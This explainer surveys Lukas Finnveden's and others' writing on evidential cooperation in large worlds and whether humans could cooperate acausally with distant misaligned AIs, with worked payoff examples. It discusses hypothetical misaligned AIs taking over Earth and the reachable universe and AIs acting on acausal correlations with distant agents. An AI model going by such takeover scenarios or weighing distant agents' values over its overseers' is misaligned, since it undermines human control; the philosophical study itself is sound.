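# Can humans cooperate with misaligned AIs through evidential cooperation in large worlds? Lukas Finnveden's "ECL with AI"

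## What is evidential cooperation in large worlds, and what did Finnveden ask about AI?

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is an idea in decision theory and ethics about how to treat agents you will never meet. The universe is probably large enough to contain many agents who reason much as you do, almost all of them too far away for you to affect or hear from. If you promote what those agents value, your choice is evidence that they promote what you value, because they reason like you. On some theories of rational choice, that evidence is a reason to promote their values. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the argument in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) under the name multiverse-wide superrationality.

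In August 2023 Lukas Finnveden, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a series of posts on the implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds. Among other things, he asked whether the distant agents include misaligned AIs, meaning AIs whose values differ greatly from what their creators, an evolved species, intended. If they do, humans might have a reason to build AI differently.

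### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to give the other $3. They choose once, without communicating, and each cares only about their own money. Whatever Bob does, Alice ends up $1 richer if she keeps her dollar, and the same is true for Bob. But each gains $2 if both pay, and nothing if both keep their money. Games with this structure are called prisoner's dilemmas.

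Now suppose Bob is a near-copy of Alice. He lacks one of her childhood memories and plays better basketball, but he thinks about strange decision problems the way she does. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best effects, holding fixed everything your act cannot affect. Alice cannot affect Bob's choice, so under CDT she keeps the dollar. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would give you the best expected outcome if you learned you had chosen it. If Alice learns that she has paid, she also learns something about how minds like hers, including Bob's, respond to this problem. In *Asymmetric ECL* (2023), Finnveden supposes that Alice thinks Bob is 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she does. Cooperating then raises her expected payoff by 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, and she would break even if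 the difference in likelihood were one third.

Those 50 percentage points are Alice's acausal influence on Bob. They measure how much more likely she thinks he is to take the matching action given that she takes hers, with no causal link between them. The number describes her beliefs, not a statistical frequency. Oesterheld points out that if two similar agents made the same choice every time, the record of their choices would show no correlation, because neither agent's choice would vary. EDT requires only that one agent's choice shifts your credence about the other's.

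Oesterheld works with a larger game, adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who coined "superrationality" for this kind of reasoning in 1983. Twenty people receive the same letter, and each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, or defect and take $5 for themselves. They get $38 each if all cooperate and $5 each if all defect, but each player gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. On EDT, a player should cooperate if doing so makes each of the others more likely to cooperate by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Between exact copies who decide deterministically, the increase is 100 percentage points.

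Many philosophers side with CDT. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the box and a smaller, visible prize. A reliable predictor has put money in the box only if they foresaw that you would take it alone. In a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both, as CDT implies, and about 20 per cent favoured taking only the closed box. Specialists in decision theory leaned further towards taking both. Oesterheld thinks the case against CDT is much stronger than the case for it, and he notes that superrationality works on most non-causal theories, so accepting it doesn't require accepting EDT in particular.

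A causal decision theorist can justify cooperating with copies of themselves in some cases. If you know that someone will copy you tonight, you can commit today to cooperating, which will cause every copy to cooperate tomorrow. But agents in other parts of the universe aren't copied from you after you commit, so your commitment can't affect them. To justify cooperating with them, you need to count the evidence your choice gives about theirs as a reason to cooperate.

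### From one near-copy to a large universe

The argument is seldom strong among people on Earth, because you usually already know a lot about the other players. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has read the players' cards for years and can predict them almost perfectly. As you hand in your card, she tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice then gives you hardly any more evidence about theirs, so you lose the reason to cooperate. But you have never observed agents too far away to exchange signals with you, so your own decision may be among the better evidence you have about how they decide.

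Oesterheld therefore applies the game to a universe with enough agents in it, which could be either infinite ordinary space or the many worlds of quantum mechanics. Some of those agents will think about cooperation in much the way you do, though they don't have to resemble you closely. Finnveden notes in *Implications of ECL* (2023) that a little evidence about each of a vast number of agents outweighs strong evidence about the few in exactly your position.

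The agents must also want different things from you, since otherwise you would help them just by pursuing your own aims. Oesterheld argues that how well an agent reasons about means doesn't determine its ends, so your decisions can correlate with those of agents who don't share your values. He gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world where little suffering remains. She can do one more unit of good by her own standard, or use the opportunity to do 100 units of good by the standards of agents who also care about art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an agent who cares mainly about art lives in a world full of it, where a great deal of suffering would be easy to prevent. Each achieves little by working on her own priority and does well if the other helps. They can't make offers, monitor each other or punish cheating, so each can rely only on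 the other probably reasoning the same way.

Unlike in ordinary trade, in evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) you may have reason to help agents who can do nothing for you, because helping them is evidence about what other agents, who can help you, will do. Oesterheld concludes that all participants should in effect maximise one weighted sum of everybody's values. The explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* gives a looser rule of thumb, which is to look for chances to benefit other agents' values more efficiently than you could benefit your own. The agents who count are roughly those who engage in ECL themselves. Finnveden calls an agent "ECL-sympathetic" if it accepts the argument and is disposed to act on it.

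### The values the argument needs

This doesn't require anything to travel faster than light. Your actions causally affect only what lies inside your future light cone, the region that a signal sent now could reach. But your choice also gives you evidence about places far outside it. Whether that matters to you depends on your values. Finnveden addresses people with universe-wide values, who would care most about the effects of their choices far outside the reachable universe if those effects were large enough. A utilitarian who counts suffering equally wherever it happens has such values, while a parent who cares only about her own children doesn't. Most people probably have a mixture, and Finnveden's advice to them concerns the universe-wide part of their values. He says he hasn't worked out whether agents with mixed values face extra trouble cooperating with agents whose values are entirely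 universe-wide.

Agents with purely local values can be left out of ECL calculations, however many there are, for two reasons. Oesterheld observes that we can't benefit an agent who is indifferent to what happens in our part of the universe. Finnveden argues in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations* (2023) that people reason about ECL to promote their universe-wide values, and an agent without such values has no analogous reason to do so. Your decision to cooperate is therefore no evidence about that agent's decision, which means you have no acausal influence on it.

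### Finnveden's posts

Finnveden published the series on his Substack and cross-posted only the overview, *Implications of ECL*, to LessWrong and the EA Forum, two sites that host much of the debate on AI risk and effective altruism. The other posts are easy to miss, but the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that did some of the early work on ECL, lists them in its *Overview* of the literature.

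The post on benefiting distant civilisations contains an estimate of how much ECL raises the importance of making misaligned AI behave better towards other civilisations. Finnveden's guess is a factor of 1.5 to 10, from cooperation with evolved aliens alone. Adding distant misaligned AIs to the partners would, he thinks, at most double the value of such work. *ECL with AI* is about a different kind of intervention: whether humans could influence misaligned AI in ways that distant misaligned AIs would welcome, and whether ECL gives humans reason to try. Two companion posts deal with matters on which the answer depends, and their titles state them: *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* and *Can we benefit the values of distant AIs?*

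The remaining three posts are technical. *Asymmetric ECL* is about agents whose options are so different that it is unclear which of their actions correspond. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden works out when agents who follow EDT would give something up to learn how strongly they correlate, and he argues that such agents have reason to help others who believe they can influence them. *Asymmetric ECL with evidence* combines the two topics.

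Finnveden warns in the overview that it is "speculative stuff", and he isn't particularly confident that any given claim in it is right.

### Humans, aliens and misaligned AIs

Finnveden sorts the agents whose values ECL might give us reason to help into other humans, evolved aliens and misaligned AIs.

Finnveden puts humans in a class of their own for practical reasons, even though almost all the expected return comes from very distant actors, no matter who gets the help on Earth. When a human holds a universe-wide value, that is direct evidence that evolved minds sometimes hold it, including minds very like ours, which strengthens the case for correlation. Humans can also tell us what they want, and we can benefit their values by supporting them, heeding their advice or staying out of conflicts with them. We can only make basic guesses about aliens, such as that they would prefer more space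 to less and cooperative neighbours to belligerent ones.

Finnveden's main human example is two groups that care about the very long-run future. One focuses on creating a great deal of good, and the other on preventing what is bad, usually suffering. Members of both have thought about ECL in similar ways, which makes it easier to believe that choices in one group are evidence about choices in the other. Finnveden tentatively thinks his own decisions are at least 10 per cent as much evidence about the decisions of people who don't share his values as about those of people who do. This would mean giving the others' values at least 10 per cent of the weight he gives his own.

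Finnveden treats aliens and misaligned AIs separately for two reasons. Evolved aliens probably have minds more like ours and face more similar decisions, so the case for cooperating with them is stronger. Also, people may soon have unusual opportunities to help or harm the values of misaligned AIs, because AI progress is fast and he isn't fully confident that humanity will create and empower only aligned systems.

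Whether Finnveden counts an AI as aligned depends on what its makers intended, not on how strange its values seem to humans. If an alien species with bizarre values builds an AI that faithfully carries them out, that AI is aligned. Helping its values is the same as helping the values of evolved aliens, so it doesn't need a separate category.

### The partners are far away

The misaligned AIs in the proposed cooperation are in remote parts of the universe, where other species have lost control of what they made. They are not the AIs that companies are building on Earth. There may be many of them. Oesterheld, in *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs*, expects many long-lasting civilisations to create AI more intelligent than themselves, because evolved minds are hard to maintain and improve. Finnveden doubts that civilisations controlled by misaligned AI are, in expectation,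 much more numerous than those whose values come from evolved species.

If humans can influence what a misaligned AI on Earth ends up wanting, they can help or harm the values of distant AIs. Suppose, for example, that many distant AIs value the proving of theorems anywhere in the universe, and that humans fail to align their own AI, which takes control and fills the reachable universe with machines that prove theorems. The distant AIs would gain by their own standards, even though they would never hear of it. They would gain nothing if the AI on Earth instead wanted something that no other agent wants. On the hypothesis Finnveden is examining, humans have a reason to help because their doing so is evidence that distant AIs are doing something for human values elsewhere. This reason doesn't depend on Earth's own AI being grateful or making a bargain with humans. Finnveden calls the topic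 "very gnarly" and finds it hard to say which changes to AI would do more good than harm.

Whether humans should help the values of AIs is also a separate question from whether ECL-sympathetic AIs would help the values of humans. Finnveden considers an AI that has taken over and leaves humanity a utopia the size of a solar system instead of killing everyone. ECL could give an AI a reason to do this only if some distant actors specifically want to preserve pre-AGI civilisations (evolved civilisations, such as ours, that have not yet built AI able to take over their future) and prefer this to the other things the AI could do with the same resources. This reason would come from the AI's own correlations with distant agents, so the AI could have it even if human choices were no evidence about what AIs do. ECL-sympathetic AIs might also trade with distant civilisations and avoid conflict with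 them, which would be good by human values to the extent that humans care about those civilisations.

ECL gives humans a reason to help AI values only if a human decision is some evidence about what distant misaligned AIs decide. Finnveden thinks this is less likely than that human decisions are evidence about what distant aliens decide, but says he is uncertain. Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, is more sceptical. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' decisions plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. This would weaken the case for helping aliens as well as AIs.

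## Are human choices evidence of what misaligned AIs choose?

Suppose you sacrifice some of what you value to help the values of distant misaligned AIs. Your choice may be evidence that distant agents who share your values make the same sacrifice, which sets those values back further. It may also be evidence that distant AIs help values other than their own, including yours, which is the benefit you hope for. Finnveden sets up the question this way for his two groups of people who care about the very long-run future. If the choice of someone in one group were equally strong evidence about both groups, she should be as inclined to help the other group's values as her own. The more her choice is evidence only about people who share her values, the less reason she has to help anyone else's.

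So the correlation between human and AI choices has to be strong enough compared with the correlation between our choices and those of agents who want what we want.

### Weak influence on very many agents

A human probably has very little acausal influence on any one distant AI. Chi Nguyen and Will Aldred address this worry in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of objections and replies that accompanies their explainer *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*. They say that a small influence could mean two things. Your choice might shift every agent's probability of cooperating by a small amount, in which case the shifts add up. Or each agent might have a small chance of being one whose choice is correlated with yours. They illustrate the second case with an example from Oesterheld, in which each of a million balls in a box independently has a one in a thousand chance of being blue.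 Any particular ball is probably not blue, but the box almost certainly contains quite a few blue ones.

The image assumes that your influence on each agent is independent of your influence on the others. If one unknown fact settles whether you influence all of the agents or none of them, adding more agents doesn't make it more likely that you influence any. Your expected influence is the same, but it now comes from a small chance of influencing an enormous number of agents, and many people distrust reasoning that relies on such chances. Nguyen and Aldred think few people should hold this all-or-nothing view unless they are already very confident in causal decision theory. A commenter on the forum version of their list cautioned that agents may have factors in common, and that you can average over the agents only after fixing those factors. An obvious one for AIs is whether artificial minds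 in general approach these problems at all as we do. If they don't, adding more AIs doesn't make it more likely that we influence any of them.

Large numbers alone also don't determine whether you should cooperate, because agents who share your values may be numerous too. The explainer gives an example with a million agents, 10,000 of whom (including you) share your values. Each can take $1 for their own values or spread $3 evenly over everyone's. Your choice makes each agent with your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to make the same choice, and each agent with other values 0.1 percentage points more likely. If you take the dollar, your values gain that dollar and about $20 more from the extra like-minded agents who do the same. If you share, you can expect about 990 extra agents with other values to share as well. Each puts three cents towards your values, which brings the total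 to about $30, so you should share.

The comparison depends mostly on the ratio of your influence on agents with other values to your influence on those who share yours, so halving or doubling both barely changes it. With these payoffs, sharing stops being worthwhile once the ratio falls below roughly a third. That threshold is specific to this example, and larger gains from cooperation would lower it. Nguyen and Aldred call the real size of the ratio "highly contested", though Nguyen personally thinks it is high enough for cooperation to be worthwhile.

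This also limits how much a wager can help the premise. Johannes Treutlein (2018), in *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, argued that the idea should guide action even if you doubt it. One such wager is that if correlations are higher than you think, more depends on your choice, so you should give that possibility extra weight. But higher correlations in general would raise your influence on agents who share your values as well as on those who don't. The wager helps the case for cooperating with AIs only if the additional correlation is with agents who have different values, and it gives no reason to expect that.

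### The same argument with different values

The best reason to expect a high ratio is that the argument for ECL hardly depends on what the reasoner values. Someone who values proofs of theorems can follow the same steps as someone who values happy lives. Finnveden gives this as a reason to think a person's decision is equally good evidence about others, whatever those others care about. If Oesterheld is right that skill in reasoning doesn't determine ends, this also applies to AIs.

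The explainer adds a reason to expect very different minds to reason alike. If there is one correct way to reason, capable reasoners should approach it, and if there isn't, successful agents should still tend to reason in similarly effective ways. Nguyen and Aldred acknowledge that others contest this. Human philosophers have also argued about Newcomb's problem for half a century without agreeing, so a shared capacity for reasoning doesn't guarantee shared conclusions in decision theory.

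However, Finnveden treats AIs as a weaker case than aliens because of differences in minds and situations. An alien species at our stage of development would face decisions similar to ours, including whether and how to build AI. A misaligned AI that has taken over instead has to decide what to do with the resources of a whole region of space.

Nguyen and Aldred respond to the difference in situations by arguing that agents can redescribe their options. Someone choosing between clapping her hands and doing nothing, where clapping sends money to another person, can think of her choice as giving or keeping. Copies of her with quite different options can do the same. Nguyen and Aldred suggest that humans and AIs likewise share an abstract decision about whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone they cooperate with through ECL. For this to work, the commitment must stand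 out to many kinds of agent, and those agents must be able to make it and be in fairly similar situations when they consider it. Nguyen and Aldred are optimistic about all three conditions, but they mention unpublished work arguing that differences in agents' options are severe enough to make ECL irrelevant.

A commenter on their post doubted that a commitment of this kind is enough. Intending to help a broad range of values doesn't ensure that your future self will do it. When your future self faces a concrete opportunity to help that requires a sacrifice, that decision is evidence about what others do when they face similar opportunities. It may not be evidence about whether agents elsewhere made the abstract commitment. If so, the differences between human and AI situations matter again at that point. An AI that can rewrite itself might also be able to bind its future conduct in a way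 that no human can, which would be another such difference.

Finnveden's estimates reflect these doubts. His guess of 10 per cent for people with other values is a lower bound, and it concerns only humans. He gives no lower bound for AIs in the overview, but he would be surprised if ECL recommended giving random AI values, or random alien values, more than half the weight of one's own. He discusses the AI case in *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?* and says that similar considerations come up there. The 10 per cent figure can't simply be applied to AIs, because it rests partly on how actual people have thought about ECL, and nobody has observed how distant misaligned AIs think.

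### Do correlations follow values?

Finnveden also raises an objection to his own symmetry argument. Most of what you know about how often people act on ECL comes from observing other people, so your own decision may add evidence mainly about agents who are especially similar to you and in especially similar situations. Shared values could be part of that similarity or usually accompany it. These agents could be a broad class spread across the universe, and your choice would still be much stronger evidence about them than about anyone else.

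DiGiovanni's model of decision-making supports a similar conclusion, but he goes further. He doubts that ECL can guide humans or early AIs, and he thinks the same is probably true of advanced superintelligences. In a later note, he wrote that his case "basically holds up", though he no longer considers the topic that important.

Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* gives one argument for this conclusion. ("Cause prio" is short for cause prioritisation, the choice of which problems to work on.) Buhler wrote the piece in 2023 and published it later, remarking that DiGiovanni makes the same case better. The first premise is that when two agents' decisions correlate, the most likely explanation is a common origin, such as shared genes, experiences or architecture. Buhler expects that unrelated agents rarely arrive at the same way of deciding independently,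 just as two animals that look and behave exactly alike are usually related. The second premise is that origins shape values too. Buhler concludes that the agents who correlate with you are a skewed sample, and that most of them will either share your values or have values you can't predict.

The first premise depends on Buhler's view that correlation requires more than accepting compatible decision theories. The two agents must also process information in similar ways and have encountered compatible evidence. Human beliefs vary with mood and with who is presenting the argument, so even one person on two different days may not meet these requirements. Buhler asks you to imagine Alice after lunch playing a prisoner's dilemma, first against herself before lunch and then against a random superrational agent in the multiverse. Surely she correlates more with her earlier self.

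The example is right about Alice, but it proves less than it seems to. If correlation is so fragile that Alice hardly correlates with herself on another day, then she also has little influence on distant agents who share her values. Fragility lowers her influence on both those agents and agents with other values, and only the ratio between the two matters. Buhler also treats correlation as all or nothing for simplicity. EDT works with degrees of belief, so it can still give some weight to agents who would probably fail the strict conditions.

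The premise about origins is harder to answer because it concerns the ratio directly. One reply is that agents with other origins and values may be far more common. Finnveden multiplies the number of agents who hold a value by their average correlation with you. If ten times as many agents share your view of suffering as share your view of a good future, and they correlate with you half as much on average, then work against suffering becomes five times as valuable relative to the alternative. Buhler concedes in a footnote that the gains could be fairly large even if only a tiny share of your correlates have other values, provided that the total is enormous. This concedes too much, since what you lose by influencing those who share your values also grows with the total. The reply works only if agents with other values outnumber those who share yours by enough to make up for their weaker correlation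 with you.

The argument also seems to apply more strongly to AIs than to aliens. Aliens at least share with us an origin in natural selection, which a distant AI does not. An AI that learned from the records of a very human-like species would have more in common with us, but by Buhler's second premise it would also be more likely to share our values, and so less likely to be the kind of agent this cooperation is for.

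### Whose estimate counts?

All of this assumes that there is a ratio to estimate. Two people with the same values and information could consider spending a little on paperclips, in the hope that an AI elsewhere that values paperclips spends a little on human happiness. One might think that their choice is strongly correlated with the AI's, and the other that the correlation is weak. Neither will ever see what the AI does, and it isn't clear what fact would make one of them right.

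In a comment on the EA Forum, Treutlein imagined an oracle that knows, for any two fully specified algorithms and their situations, which joint outputs are possible. Given full specifications, the algorithms are either logically identical or they aren't, so intermediate degrees of correlation come from our uncertainty about the other agent's algorithm, its situation and perhaps the oracle's answers. Treutlein could imagine concluding that humans never correlate with anything.

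A defender of EDT can accept most of this, since EDT already uses the agent's own credences. The agent has to act on its best estimate, as it does with other one-off events. Two humans who disagree can also compare the reasoning behind their estimates, which may bring those estimates closer.

Humans and distant AIs can't compare what they know, though, and the AI's estimate matters to us as well as our own. An AI will help human values on ECL grounds only if it thinks that doing so is evidence that its own values will benefit. Given what each side knows, humans could reasonably believe that they influence AIs while the AIs reasonably believe that they have no influence on humans.

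### What an AI has already learned

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden works out what happens when influence runs one way. Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send $3 to one of the others, or $2 to send $3 to each of them. Alice thinks she has an influence of 0.5 on Bob and none on Carol. Bob thinks he has the same influence on Carol and none on Alice, and Carol thinks she has the same influence on Alice and none on Bob. If Alice pays Bob, that is evidence that Bob pays Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If Alice pays Carol, who thinks she can influence Alice, that is evidence that Bob pays the person who thinks they can influence him, which is Alice. Her expected gain is then 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. So each of them pays only the person who can influence them.

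Finnveden expects the result to generalise. You probably have no acausal reason to benefit an agent that doesn't think it can influence you. You may have one if the agent thinks it can, provided that the chain of influence eventually leads back to you.

Knowledge can produce this kind of asymmetry, because an EDT agent can't influence what it has already learned. Finnveden gives a version in which the three sit in a circle and, before deciding, each learns whether the neighbour on their right has paid. Each then has little influence on the neighbour to their right, whose choice they already roughly know, and a good deal of influence on the neighbour to their left.

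Nguyen and Aldred raise the possibility that distant superintelligences already know everything about us and our actions, which would leave nothing for them to influence. We know almost nothing about them, so we might still regard our choices as evidence about theirs. On Finnveden's principle, that wouldn't give us reason to help them, because we have reason to help agents who think they can influence us, and these AIs wouldn't think so. Even if a longer chain of influence led from us through the AIs and back to us, we should help whoever came just before us in the chain.

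But Finnveden's proof assumes that an agent can't affect what another believes about its choice, except through its influence on the other's own choice. This excludes cases where you cooperate because the other agent will predict your cooperation and respond to it. An AI that models human civilisations in detail could violate the assumption by predicting our choices and responding to them. Nguyen and Aldred class cooperation based on such predictions as acausal trade, which is usually a separate mechanism from ECL. Finnveden suspects that his conclusions would need many more caveats if he allowed it.

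Cooperation could also survive what an AI learns if the AI fixes its policy early. Finnveden asks what kind of successor an EDT agent would build. In his example, Alice and Bob each choose a program to play a prisoner's dilemma for them, in which paying $1 gives the other side $10. One available program always defects. The other decides using its maker's original beliefs, and any two programs of this kind almost certainly act alike. Alice thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob picks the second program. If she picks it too, her program will calculate that cooperating is worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4, and will cooperate. But by assumption, Alice's choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or his program does. She therefore expects the second program only to lose her a dollar, and picks the program that always defects.

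Finnveden suspects that this holds in general, and that an EDT agent wants its successor to cooperate on the basis of the parent's correlations at the time of the choice, rather than the successor's own. The successor can then learn almost anything about the universe and still help the agents that the parent had reason to help.

The successor would also investigate who those agents were. Finnveden returns to the circle of three and supposes that each influence of 0.5 is an even chance of total influence or none, and that anyone can find out which for 10 cents. If Alice pays Carol only when she finds that she can influence Bob, she saves half her payments. But Bob is then likely to follow the same policy, and her expected gain drops from $0.50 to $0.15. If she instead pays Carol only when she finds that Carol can influence her, her expected gain is $0.90. The successor should therefore look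 for evidence about who could influence its parent. It should ignore what the parent actually chose, since considering that would predictably destroy the influence others thought they had.

For misaligned AIs, this means the relevant correlation is between human choices and those of an early AI, when it settles how its successors will decide. At that point, the AI may not know much more about distant civilisations than we do, so the premise is easier to believe than it would be for a superintelligence that had already learned about us. The argument requires the AI to follow something like EDT and to think about these matters before it learns too much, and DiGiovanni's doubts also apply to early AIs.

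It is also unclear whether anyone should encourage an AI to do this. In the discussion under the list of objections, Nguyen suggested making AIs aware of ECL early, so that they don't accidentally weaken their correlations with other agents. But Finnveden has raised the possibility of keeping early AI systems from thinking about such topics until they and we are more competent, because premature commitments and badly timed learning could both do lasting harm.

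## When would cooperation pay both humans and AIs, and what could each side give?

Even if human choices are evidence about what AIs choose, it isn't obvious which human choices correspond to which AI choices. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, Alice cooperating corresponds to Bob cooperating. But humans and misaligned AIs face such different decisions that neither can take the other's action, so we have to specify which AI action corresponds to a given human action.

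### Matching actions

Like Nguyen and Aldred, Finnveden looks for the match in a more abstract decision. But a general resolution to help other agents' values doesn't tell anyone how much to help. He therefore sketches a more exact procedure, which looks for a joint policy, meaning an assignment of actions to all the agents who are trying to decide what to do. The policy should meet three conditions:

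- You expect your values to do better if you follow the procedure than if you pursue them without regard to acausal reasons.
- Every other agent expects the same for its own values, given its own beliefs about whom it influences.
- Agents can settle on the policy without talking. For example, it divides the gains fairly, and no other policy would be better for some agents and worse for none.

The matching action is to follow the procedure, whatever it requires of each agent. The reasons for following it don't depend on anyone's particular circumstances, so Finnveden thinks your decision to follow it could plausibly be strong evidence that others follow it too.

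Suppose Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each chooses without seeing what the other does. Suppose also that a procedure tells Alice to pay and Bob to send $2.33, and each thinks that following it makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice then expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, both about $0.17.

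### The condition for two agents

Whether a deal like this exists depends on how much influence the agents have and how cheaply they can help each other. Finnveden uses the following symbols:

- cAB is Alice's acausal influence on Bob, by her estimate, and cBA is Bob's influence on Alice, by his.
- lA is what Alice loses by doing her part, and gB is what Bob gains from it.
- lB is what Bob loses by doing his part, and gA is what Alice gains from it.

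Alice loses lA for certain and becomes more likely, by cAB, to receive gA. The deal is worthwhile for her if cAB·gA > lA, and for Bob if cBA·gB > lB. Now suppose Bob can do more or less than his original part, so that a factor k multiplies both his loss and Alice's gain. The two conditions become:

k·cAB·gA / lA > 1 and cBA·gB / (k·lB) > 1

If both hold, the product of the two left-hand sides is also greater than 1, and k cancels out of that product. Conversely, if the product is greater than 1, Bob can choose the k that makes the two sides equal, and then both are greater than 1. So a deal that suits both exists if and only if:

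cAB·cBA · (gA·gB)/(lA·lB) > 1

The ratio gB/lA is Alice's leverage at helping Bob, or how much he gains for each unit she loses. Similarly, gA/lB is Bob's leverage at helping Alice. In the dollar example, Alice's leverage is 5 and Bob's is 1, so the expression is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 = 1.25 and a deal exists. If each had an influence of 0.4, the expression would be 0.8, and no transfer would benefit both.

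The result doesn't depend on the units used to measure utility. If you multiply all of Alice's utilities by ten, gA and lA both grow tenfold and the expression stays the same. This helps with humans and AIs, whose values have no common unit.

### The condition in a large world

In Finnveden's next example, Alice wants as many paperclips as possible and Bob wants as many staples as possible, anywhere in the universe. A paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1 where Alice lives, but both cost $6 where Bob lives. Alice can make six staples for each paperclip she gives up, so lA is 1 and gB is 6. Bob can make one paperclip for each staple he gives up, so lB and gA are both 1. If each has an influence of 0.1 on the other, the expression comes to 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.06, which is too low for a deal.

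But suppose the universe contains nA paperclip maximisers in Alice's position and nB staple maximisers in Bob's, where both numbers are vast. Let cAA be the influence that each paperclip maximiser thinks it has on each of the others, and cBB the same for staple maximisers. The symbols cAB and cBA now stand for the influence of each member of one group on each member of the other.

The paperclips that Alice herself gives up hardly matter any more. Almost the whole cost of cooperating is that the other paperclip maximisers become more likely to give up paperclips too. The deal is worthwhile for Alice if:

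nB·cAB·gA > nA·cAA·lA

and for Bob if:

nA·cBA·gB > nB·cBB·lB

When you multiply the two inequalities, nA and nB appear on both sides and cancel. If one side can adjust how much it gives, as before, a deal exists whenever:

(cAB·cBA)/(cAA·cBB) · (gA·gB)/(lA·lB) > 1

If each agent has an influence of 0.2 on others with its own values, the expression is (0.01/0.04) × 6 = 1.5, and a deal is possible. Influence between the groups is as weak as before, but agents also have only weak influence on their own kind, so they give up less by cooperating.

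Whether both groups can benefit from a deal doesn't depend on how many agents are in each, because the terms can be adjusted to compensate. If the groups are equally large, both benefit as long as each staple maximiser makes between two and three paperclips for every six staples that each paperclip maximiser makes. If there are ten times as many paperclip maximisers as staple maximisers, each staple maximiser has to make between 20 and 30 paperclips for the same six staples.

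For cooperation to work, the two groups have to agree on how numerous each of them is. Finnveden points out that agents may reasonably disagree about this, because each can take its own existence as evidence that agents like it are common. Suppose paperclip maximisers think they are twice as numerous as staple maximisers, and staple maximisers think the reverse. Alice, a paperclip maximiser, then needs more than four paperclips from each staple maximiser, but Bob, a staple maximiser, is willing to make fewer than one and a half. No deal suits both, though one would if they agreed on their relative numbers.

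The derivation also assumes that all members of a group share the same situation and beliefs, and that this is common knowledge, meaning everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Distant agents who have never communicated can only guess at each other's beliefs. Finnveden is optimistic that cooperation could still work despite a good deal of variation and uncertainty, though fair deals would be harder to find. He leaves open whether the procedure still works when everyone is making wild guesses about everyone else's guesses. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) builds a more general model that also relies on common knowledge, and on all agents having the same prior probabilities. Treutlein calls these assumptions unrealistic, at least for humans.

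### How much leverage would humans and AIs need?

Let A now stand for pre-AGI civilisations with our values, and B for misaligned AIs that share a different set of values. The influence part of the condition is the product of two ratios. The first, cAB/cAA, is our influence on the AIs divided by our influence on civilisations that share our values. The second, cBA/cBB, is the AIs' influence on those civilisations divided by the AIs' influence on each other.

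Finnveden is fairly convinced that the product of the two ratios is below 1 in all reasonable cases, since agents usually have more influence on those who resemble them. One ratio could still be above 1. For example, someone who accepts EDT might think that many AIs accept it but almost nobody in pre-AGI civilisations does. She would then think she has more influence on the average AI than on the average agent in a civilisation like ours. But those AIs would also doubt that they could influence pre-AGI civilisations, which would lower the other ratio.

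Nobody knows how large the ratios are. If each were 0.1, their product would be 0.01, so the combined leverage would have to be greater than 100. The two sides could achieve this if each gave the other more than ten times what it lost. If the ratios were 0.5, a combined leverage of just over 4 would be enough, and if they were 0.01, it would have to be over 10,000. If AIs already know so much about us that they think they have no influence on us, cBA is zero and no amount of leverage is enough.

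So unless the correlations are strong, cooperation requires opportunities to help the other side a lot while giving up little. Humans may have some of these. For example, two ways of training an AI might serve human aims about equally well but differ in what the AI would want if alignment failed. Choosing between them for the sake of distant AIs would then set back human values very little. However, the distant AIs gain less if the effort often makes no difference. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a misaligned AI takes over in one case out of ten, and that the choice of training method changes its values in one out of ten of those cases. The distant AIs' expected gain is then only a hundredth of what it would be if the effort were certain to succeed, but humans give up just as much.

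How much AIs can benefit humans depends on what those humans value. Someone who wants at least some flourishing life in every region of space could gain a lot from a tiny share of an AI's resources. A utilitarian who values every additional happy life equally gains only in proportion to the resources the AI gives up, unless the AI can create such lives using unusually few resources.

Treutlein shows how much such differences matter in a model with two kinds of agent, each of which can invest in either kind's values. The gains from trade shrink as the agents become less confident that the other kind is common. When utility grows with the square root of the resources invested, the gains shrink roughly with the square of that confidence. They shrink more slowly when utility grows with the logarithm, because the first resources invested in a set of values are then worth far more than later ones.

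### What could each side give?

An AI that controls a region of space can use some of its resources to promote the universe-wide values of pre-AGI civilisations. A civilisation that hasn't built AGI has no comparable resources, but it can affect what kind of AI takes over if alignment fails. Finnveden suggests building AI so that, if it turns out misaligned with us, it is more likely to succeed in promoting values that distant misaligned AIs would approve of. Both the AI's goals and its competence would matter to those distant AIs.

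Finnveden would leave most decisions about ECL to the future. Later actors will know more about which values exist elsewhere, and they will directly decide how to use the resources of space. But if a misaligned AI takes over, humans may have no say after that, so they would have to influence its values beforehand.

In his post on benefiting distant civilisations, Finnveden lists several changes that could make a misaligned AI behave better towards others. Developers could try to avoid spite (a desire for others to do badly) and values that make an AI unwilling to compromise. They could try to prevent bad early decisions, such as rushed commitments, which are easier to affect because they come soon after training. They could also try to make the AI ECL-sympathetic.

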